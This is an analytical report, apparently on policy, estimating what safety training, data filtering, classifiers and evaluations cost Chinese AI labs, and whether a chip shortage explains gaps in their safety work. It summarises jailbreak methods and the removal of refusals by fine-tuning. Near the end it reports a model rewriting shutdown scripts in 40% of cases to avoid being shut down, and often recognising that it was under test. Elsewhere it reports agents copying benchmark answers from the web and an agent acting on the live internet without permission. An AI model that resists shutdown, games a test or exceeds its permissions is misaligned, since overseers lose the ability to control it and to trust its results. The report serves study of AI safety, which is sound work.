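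In a typical setup, finding the perturbation takes about two-thirds of the compute, so this kind of training uses about three times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. If that also holds for the 40-billion-parameter model, the $270 run would cost about $800 with internal perturbations and $4,000 to $18,000 with a text search.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a way to reduce compute further by finding many perturbations at once. Finding one in T steps takes 2T passes through the model, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Finding K together takes the same 2T passes, or 2T ÷ K per perturbation, but requires about K times as much memory for intermediate results.

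Labs can also have a second model write jailbreaks in ordinary language, which is closer to what real attackers do. Suppose a lab makes a million attempts, and its model processes 2,000 tokens in each. This would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about $1,800 at 5% utilization. Adding an attacking model and a grader, each the same size as the lab's model, would raise the cost to roughly $5,400. Ten rounds, each followed by a $270 fine-tuning run, would cost under $60,000.

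The grader may also need adversarial training, because a model in reinforcement learning can find answers that the grader scores too highly. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness grader, whose scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Making a small grader more robust takes little compute. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training of a 3-billion-parameter grader took about 36 H100-hours, and the most demanding test of the trained grader took another 24.

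### Filtering the pre-training data

All the methods so far train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it. Someone who downloads the weights can undo that training with further fine-tuning, often in a few hundred steps. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. This filtering matters most for open-weight models.

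In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and a small language model checked those. More than 90% of documents passed without this second check. The researchers then pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of filtered text.

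Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous biology and about the same scores on general tests. The models also resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, over ten times as much as the best earlier methods. But that much fine-tuning costs only about $30 in compute for such a small model, so a determined attacker could do much more of it. The models could also still use dangerous information in the prompt.

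The filtering added 0.83% to the FLOP needed for training, but about 8% to the chip time. It occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one of the models would take about 35,000 chip-hours at 25% utilization. Part of the difference is probably because the keyword search ran on ordinary processors.

Filtering should be a smaller share of the training cost for a bigger model, because its cost depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. Filtering 15 trillion tokens at the same speed would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost $160,000. Pre-training the 40-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $8 million, so filtering would add 2%.

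Mistakes make filtering expensive. A lab can repeat a failed fine-tuning run the same afternoon, but it has to pre-train a model to find out whether a filter works. O'Brien and colleagues did at least four long pre-training runs with different filters, at roughly $65,000 each by the assumptions used here. Filtering also has to wait for a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so it could not have filtered the data for GLM-5.3 without pre-training a new base.

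### Classifiers that run with every query

A classifier that screens requests and answers takes little compute to train, but it uses compute for as long as the service runs. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

Attackers then found ways around it, such as hiding the pieces of a harmful question in computer code or having the model answer in metaphors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which used about 50% more compute than the first system. They then cut compute use to a fortieth of what that classifier needed by screening in two stages. A simple check reads numbers the model has already computed while answering,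 and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These figures imply that the newest system adds about 0.9% to the compute needed to run the model (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This is approximate because the systems protected different Claude models.

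The compute explanation is more plausible here than for any of the other methods. A lab that spends $100 million a year on serving customers would have spent nearly $24 million more on the first system, about 80 times the cost of the reinforcement learning run above. DeepSeek was so short of serving capacity in November 2026 that it limited free users. If each query had needed 23.7% more compute, the same chips would have served about a fifth fewer queries.

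The classifier design that Anthropic published in January 2026 would add only 0.9% to compute, so compute has since been a much weaker reason to go without a classifier. Building one still takes skill, though Alibaba offers a free classifier, Qwen3Guard. A classifier on a developer's own service can't block misuse by people who download the weights and run the model themselves, but it could have helped against the attacks that Struppek and colleagues made on DeepSeek's service.

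### The cost of finding a recipe

The estimates so far assume that the lab already knows what to do. A defender of the compute explanation could fairly object that most of the spending goes to experiments before the final run. Final training runs were only 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending, so everything else cost about seven times as much.

Safety training recipes can fail unexpectedly. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) found that training models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 did not improve their safety much. The STAR-1 and RealSafe teams also trained on R1's answers and got large improvements. The STAR-1 team gave R1 written safety policies and discarded nearly all of R1's answers, while the RealSafe team told R1 to refuse and kept only the clear refusals. A lab starting from nothing would have had to learn by experiment that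 such details matter.

The table shows what repeated attempts at the full $290,000 run would cost at three levels of utilization. The percentages are shares of Z.ai's $216 million.

| Full-scale attempts | 10% utilization | 5% utilization | 1% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.14 million (0.07%) | $0.29 million (0.13%) | $1.4 million (0.7%) |
| 10 | $1.4 million (0.7%) | $2.9 million (1.3%) | $14 million (6.7%) |
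| 50 | $7.2 million (3.3%) | $14 million (6.7%) | $72 million (33%) |

A lab on Z.ai's 2025 budget could not afford the bottom right corner, but that would be a strange way to do research, because labs usually try ideas on small models first, as DeepSeek did before training R1. An experiment with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens uses a hundredth of the compute, so 100 of them use as much as one full run. Some lessons will not carry over to the large model, so the lab will need several full-scale runs. Ten seems a reasonable allowance, which would cost 1 or 2% of Z.ai's budget unless utilization is very poor.

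Labs also have to repeat safety training, because later training can undo it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which covers 32 open models, reports that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. A lab that releases six versions a year might need six final runs, which would cost a total of $1.7 million at 5% utilization, but it would not need to find the training recipe again.

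These sums could have mattered to Z.ai or MiniMax in 2025, when spending an extra $3 million on safety would have meant giving up other experiments. They are much less likely to be an obstacle for DeepSeek, which has since raised about $23 billion, or for ByteDance.

### Lost capability

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, which researchers call the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop. The tax is usually small in published results, at about one point on average for STAR-1 and less than 1% for R1-Safe. But the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model lost three points, and a point or two can decide which of two competing models ranks higher.

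Repairing the loss could cost more than the safety training did. Z.ai spent about $27 million on its final training runs. If the repair added 5% to that, which is a guess, it would cost $1.35 million, nearly five times the cost of the reinforcement learning.

There are cheaper ways to avoid the problem. Sun and colleagues train on reasoning problems at the same time as safety. At each step, they calculate which change to the weights would most improve safety (gₛ) and which would most improve reasoning (gᵣ). If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

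new gₛ = gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ ÷ ‖gᵣ‖²) × gᵣ

The remainder improves safety without harming reasoning, at least for small steps. If the reasoning problems take as much compute as the safety problems, the cost of the run doubles from $290,000 to $580,000. Other teams freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, or write shorter reasoning into their safety examples, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

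Even where a lab has to repair the damage, the cost probably rises with the size of its training runs. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, so the same 5% would have cost it about $24 million. A rich lab and a poor one would then give up a similar share of their compute. The safety tax therefore gives both a reason to do less safety training, and a chip shortage does not make that reason much stronger.

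DeepSeek has accepted a loss of this kind to make its model's answers easier to read. R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language when it trained R1. It kept the reward even though it slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model.

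## What safety evaluations cost in compute, people and time

After training a model to behave safely, a lab has to find out whether the training worked and what the model could do for someone who got around it. Nearly all the compute for this goes into inference, so the cost depends on four numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A plain question-and-answer test costs almost nothing. If a lab asks 10,000 harmful questions once each and the model uses 1,000 tokens per question, the test takes 10 million tokens, which cost $10 at $1 per million. Trying every question with 30 jailbreaks, at 2,000 tokens per attempt, takes 600 million tokens and costs $600. Using a second model to grade the answers might double the bill.

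Evaluating agents costs more because they work in many steps and process all their earlier work again at each one. Running 1,000 tasks ten times each, at one million tokens per attempt, uses 10 billion tokens, which costs $10,000 at $1 per million tokens.

| Test | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions, asked once | 10 million | $10 |
| The same questions with 30 jailbreaks | 600 million | $600 |
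| 1,000 agent tasks, ten attempts of 1 million tokens | 10 billion | $10,000 |
| The same agent tasks on ten versions of the model | 100 billion | $100,000 |
| 100 very long agent tasks, ten attempts of 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion | $1 million |

A dollar per million tokens is close to what a lab would pay on its own chips. Processing 10 billion tokens with the 40-billion-parameter model from the safety training estimates takes 2 × 40 billion × 10 billion = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 5% utilization, that is about 4,500 H800-hours, or $9,000, and 64 chips would finish in three days. Running agents probably costs less per token, because a server can store its calculations for earlier steps instead of repeating them.

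The best-documented safety shortfall in Chinese models is that they comply with disguised harmful requests. Tests for this need among the least compute of any in the table, so a chip shortage is a poor explanation for not running them.

The rarer a failure is, the more attempts a lab needs to find it. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a lab needs about 3 ÷ p attempts, which is 30 if the failure rate is 10% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At a million tokens per attempt and $1 per million tokens, 3,000 attempts cost $3,000 for one scenario and $300,000 for a hundred.

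Labs also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and they have to repeat many tests after every update. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on predicting the result of an agent's run before it finishes, notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of evaluation runs. Pythia, a set of small research models, is an extreme case with 2,464 published checkpoints. Testing every checkpoint of a small model can take more compute than training it did.

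### Longer tasks need larger token budgets

Testers have to decide when to stop an agent that has not yet succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular showed how much the stopping point affects tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

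Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens adds 25 points, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

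AISI later extended the work to other subjects. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. These round numbers rise faster than AISI's fitted trend, in which a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Under that trend, a 40-hour week of work needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long task, not a thousand times as many. The billion-token attempts in the table are therefore probably at the high end for a week's work.

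Testing a model with a small token budget makes it look safer than it is. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours. A lab short of compute might therefore run all the right tests but stop them too early, and report in good faith that its model is not dangerous. Compute scarcity would then partly explain the weak safety testing, but a count of published tests would not show this.

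*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than others. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within AISI's usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Hacking tasks allow this, so hacking is one of the dangers that take more compute to test for properly.

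### Published bills from 2025 and 2026

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, has published its costs in unusual detail (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. They used about 2.5 billion tokens, at an average price of around $16 per million. The average was that high because several of the models were expensive American ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

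Other figures come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives costs for a cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into.

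| Evaluation | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight HAL benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One pass over a long software benchmark | Over $2,200 for the most expensive model | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent trying to replicate 20 machine learning papers | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Artificial Analysis's main set of benchmarks | $1,071 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $948 for Kimi K2.6, $544 for GLM-5.1, $4,811 for Claude Opus 4.7 | Artificial Analysis |
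| One cyber range run of 100 million tokens | $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 for GLM-5.2, $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | AISI |

Most of these benchmarks measure capability, but a safety test of the same length on the same model costs about the same. AISI runs its cyber range ten times per model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ten runs would cost about $12 at DeepSeek's advertised price. That price may not cover all of DeepSeek's costs, but even a hundred times as much, about $1,200, would be trivial for the company.

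According to the Hugging Face article, evaluation has become a serious compute burden. Repeating every HAL run eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, which is a lot for a university group. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model and benchmark are still missing from the HAL data because agent evaluations are so expensive. But the $320,000 covers nine models, and a developer testing only its own model would pay about $36,000. For models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, evaluation still looks negligible, according to the Hugging Face article.

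Testers can also reduce these costs. The Hugging Face article reports that researchers have cut the compute for simple question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth or less of the original without changing the rankings much, but for agent benchmarks they have cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. AISI has released a free tool that stops testing once a result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes trials in which the tool saved 57 to 97% of the planned runs. Those trials used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing. The saving would be smaller for long agent tasks if the tester had planned only a few attempts at each.

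### Fine-tuning a model to find the worst it can do

Open-weight models need more demanding tests than closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model.

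Before release, OpenAI therefore modified the larger model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The resulting versions generally did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

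OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum on chip time. It did not publish what it spent itself, but $1 million to $10 million would have been 0.5 to 4.6% of Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute. Of the tests described here, this one best supports the compute explanation. Even OpenAI lacked the capacity to repeat the exercise on every model it used for comparison, so it compared its own fine-tuned model with rival models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way.

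The test required software and expertise as well as chips. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, and they needed specialists to assemble some of the training data, so a lab without biologists could not have done the same work, however many chips it had. The researchers list the small size and limited variety of that data among the study's weaknesses.

A lab that cannot spend $1 million on this test could still learn a good deal for a few thousand dollars by removing a model's refusals, which takes far less training than building up new skills. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, and the extra training in hacking made little difference. This may not hold for newer models.

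### A trial with 153 novices

A model that scores well on biology questions may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory, and testing whether it helps requires human volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

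In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. If they earned $25 an hour, which is a guess, their pay alone came to about $570,000. The study also needed staff and a laboratory equipped for work with moderately hazardous organisms. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens, so the 77 people with access to AI used at most 108 million, which would cost about $8,000 even at $75 per million.

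The trial was too small to settle the question. Because far fewer people succeeded than the team had expected, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the core tasks. A more conclusive trial would need more people or more weeks, but almost no additional chips.

A trial like this would also take too long to repeat for each release if a lab puts out a major model every six months. This one ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time the companies had released newer models. Labs can share the cost, though. The trial covered models from three developers, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American AI companies set up.

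### Staff, test environments and time

For routine tests, skilled people are usually harder to find than chips. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At $4,000 per engineer per week, setting up nine benchmarks would cost $36,000, nearly as much as all the model use in HAL's 21,730 runs. Shared software has since cut setup time to hours, and Chinese labs can download it for free.

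Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did, because scores can be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Another model can search the records for such cases, but people have to check what it finds.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes a standard evaluation as six runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review suspicious runs. If each run cost $10, the average for AISI's 50-million-token cyber tests, the 1,000 runs would cost $10,000. METR is not subject to export controls,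 yet it says its limited capacity forces it to skip some models.

METR also pays professionals to attempt the tasks, to measure how long each one takes a person. If three contractors at $100 an hour each spend 16 hours on a task, timing it costs $4,800. Ten attempts by a model at 100 million tokens each would cost $1,000. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and making longer tasks will take more of this human work.

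Tests of hacking ability need somewhere safe for the agent to work. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own networks, with several operating systems and defensive software. The networks run mainly on ordinary computers, which a Chinese lab can buy, but designing them takes security engineers. AISI also keeps its tasks private, partly because a model might otherwise learn the answers in training, so other labs have to build their own.

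A badly sealed test environment can be dangerous. In ten of AISI's 122 runs of one cyber challenge, an agent acted on the live internet without permission, targeting real people and organisations. A lab with a small security team has good reason to be cautious about running such tests, since even an institute that specialises in them made this mistake.

Time before release is the other common limit, and more chips only partly relieve it. They let a lab run more attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt must still happen in order, and human review takes just as long. A lab that finishes training a week before its announcement date can run thousands of jailbreak tests, but probably not a METR-style evaluation, and certainly not a trial with volunteers.

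Compute is therefore the main constraint only for the largest tests, such as worst-case fine-tuning and very long agent tasks repeated on many model versions. For most other tests, a Chinese lab is more likely to run out of specialists or time. A chip shortage can leave the safety team less time before a deadline if it has to wait for shared chips, but a team with 64 chips of its own could do most of the work described here.

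### Why evaluation weighs more on small labs

When a lab builds a smaller model, pre-training compute falls faster than the compute needed for safety testing. Halving both the model's size and the amount of training text cuts pre-training compute to a quarter. The same safety tests still use the same number of tokens, but each token needs half as much compute, so testing compute falls only by half and its ratio to pre-training compute doubles. Staff and test environments cost as much as before.

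*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely capability evaluations might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". Spending $3 million would equal 0.06% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, 1.4% of Z.ai's disclosed spending and 2.1% of MiniMax's. This would burden the small labs, but 2% is still a modest amount to spend on finding out what a model can do.

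Small labs can avoid some of this work. If a model fails the easy hacking tasks, the lab can skip the hard ones, and a lab several months behind the leaders can learn from published tests of stronger models which dangers to look for. It cannot rely on another lab's refusal results in the same way, because each model's safeguards fail differently, but refusal tests take fewer resources.

### Testing by outsiders after release

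Once a model's weights are public, an outside group can pay to test it without needing the developer's chips, staff or permission. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, and CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the month it was released. METR has also measured DeepSeek and Moonshot models, though it first has to find a company that runs the weights correctly and does not keep METR's private test questions.

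Outsiders can therefore run tests that a Chinese lab lacks the compute to run, but they usually start too late to affect the release. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once the weights are public, because people can keep and share copies.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left outsiders little time to test the model before then. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a small selection of cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

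Neither institute could have made Moonshot wait, but Moonshot could have given them earlier access and agreed to hold back the weights until they finished. This would have taken Moonshot some time and very little compute.

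## The safety work Chinese labs already do

Chinese labs do a good deal of safety work despite the chip shortage. Much of it checks whether a model's answers are acceptable to the Chinese authorities, because companies must show this before they can launch a public chatbot in China. Testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (an AI system escaping effective human control) is mostly voluntary, and much less of it is public.

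### What a lab must test before a public launch

Companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 registrations, including 67 for Alibaba and three for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has released many more than three models, so one registration presumably covers several versions.

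*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets out the tests. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that ignores it risks being refused registration. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

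The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks),** such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods
- **Discrimination (9),** for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation
- **Commercial violations (5),** such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- **Violations of other people's rights (7),** including defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's health
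- **Inaccurate or useless answers (2)** in sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling

A lab writes banks of test questions about these risks, updates them at least once a month, and tests its model on random samples. It also has to check its training data.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
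| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data | – | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of all data by software | 96% acceptable in the human check, 98% in the software check |

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a lab can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. It can't rely on an outside filter either, because the 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing.

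TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version from China's cybersecurity standards committee, had the same pass marks but required three samples of 1,000 answers: one checked by people, one by keyword search and one by a classifier. Companies had to submit the results when they registered. If a company did the tests itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report.

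The 2024 version also told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard omits this passage, and none of its 31 risks specifically covers these dangers. A catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit might cover weapon-making instructions, but a lab can comply without measuring its model's capabilities in biology or hacking.

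It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated both documents, doubts in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that companies rushing to release new models will follow them all. It was also unclear in 2024 how registration worked, and the lawyers and documents consulted for ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* sometimes contradicted each other on this.

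### What the required tests cost

The minimum samples come to 2,600 questions. At 1,000 tokens per question and $1 per million tokens, running them costs $2.60.

Companies probably run many more. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Running 70,000 would cost $70, and repeating that every month on ten versions of a model would cost $8,400 a year.

Checking the training data takes more compute, because a lab must filter all of it before use. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for dangerous biology would cost about $160,000 to run on 15 trillion tokens. Rechecking a tenth of the data at the same speed would cost another $16,000. A lab that relies mainly on keywords would pay much less, and it would filter out a lot of low-quality data anyway.

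Human review costs more than running the test questions. People have to read at least 1,000 answers, 600 refusal-test responses and 4,000 pieces of training data. At two minutes each, that takes about 187 hours, or nearly five weeks for one person. Even at $5 an hour, the review would cost over $900, compared with $2.60 for the compute.

The standard also calls for a second person to review every labelled example that a lab uses for safety training. Reviewing 15,000 examples, the number in the RealSafe study, would take another 500 hours. The lab also needs staff to monitor the service after launch, in proportion to the size of the service.

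A small company can pay someone to handle the paperwork. A ChinaTalk reporter, posing as a student with a start-up, got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), and one vendor promised the documents in 15 working days. The CAC's review then typically takes two to five months, and that delay could cost a lab more than all the tests.

Registration can also help a company get compute. Some Chinese cities and districts offer compute subsidies and cash rewards that only registered companies can claim, though registration alone rarely guarantees the money. A lab short of chips therefore has an extra reason to do the tests required for registration.

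### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have done voluntarily

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It tested the model on six public benchmarks and more than a thousand questions of its own, in Chinese and English. It compared R1 with models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the external filter used on its own service. It rated the model's safety as moderate without the filter, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better with it. Jailbreaks greatly increased the share of unsafe answers. DeepSeek advised anyone running the open weights to add a comparable filter.

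The filter uses little compute. It searches each conversation for risky keywords and sends only those that match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review. If one conversation in 20 matched and V3 read it in full, the reviews would add about 5% to the compute needed to run R1.

Alibaba has released safety classifiers that anyone can use. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds, both of which label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. A strict service can block controversial text that a more relaxed one would allow. One kind of classifier checks a whole request or answer, and the other checks each token as the model generates it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Alibaba reports that the classifiers match or beat existing ones on English, Chinese and multilingual benchmarks.

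The classifiers have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Running the largest on everything that a model with 40 billion active parameters processes would add about 20% to the computation, and running the smallest would add 1.5%. Alibaba trained them on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, training the largest classifier on that data once would take about 64 H800-hours, or $130. Labelling the examples probably cost far more.

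In May 2024, Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to assess their models for severe risks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Z.ai did not publish one by then.

Z.ai has said publicly that it uses NetEase, a Chinese internet company, to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, according to ChinaTalk. Outsourcing lets the lab test its models without tying up its own specialists, and possibly without using its own chips. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests from this statement.

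The evidence on ByteDance and Moonshot is thinner. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit with the same rank as Douyin and ByteDance's model lab, Seed. The unit grew out of a team that collects, cleans and generates training data, and that is still most of its reported work. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in an October 2026 headline that Moonshot's model, Kimi, "curbs cyber offense".

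Labs also pass up chances to show their safety work even when doing so requires no chips. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, so labs that aren't under export controls also fail to respond.

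Companies submit test results to the regulator for registration but don't have to publish them. China Economic Review notes that the companies in the SemiAnalysis count may have tested models privately. They almost certainly ran at least the content tests on the models behind registered chatbots.

### The assessment DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026, DeepSeek became an exception among Chinese labs, which usually say little about frontier risks. It paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, to test the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings.

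Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with an earlier V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested:

- **Cyberattacks:** it can help people find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
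- **Biology:** it beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.
- **Chemistry:** it knows a lot, but scored below the strongest models tested.
- **Manipulation:** its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models.
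- **Loss of control:** it has limited ability to copy or improve itself. But without guardrails it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down, compared with 12% with them.

The model often recognised that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown test, so the 40% figure may not reflect how it would behave in ordinary use. But the figure is close to the 39% that Fangcun found for V4.1 Flash.

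The model was again weakest at resisting attacks. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to it, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia AI ran all its tests through an API, so the compute they likely used is easy to bound. If it gave each model 500 agent tasks, with ten attempts per task and a million tokens per attempt, both with and without guardrails, the two DeepSeek models would have used 20 billion tokens. In mid-November, OpenRouter's users used that many tokens with V4.1 Flash about every three and a half minutes. V4 Pro is larger, but even at ten times the compute per token, the tests would have used about as much compute as half an hour of that traffic.

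The assessment came out ten days after DeepSeek limited its free users for lack of chips, so the shortage did not stop DeepSeek from getting its model tested for all the main frontier risks. DeepSeek may not have been able to do this earlier, because it had far less money before its 2026 funding rounds.

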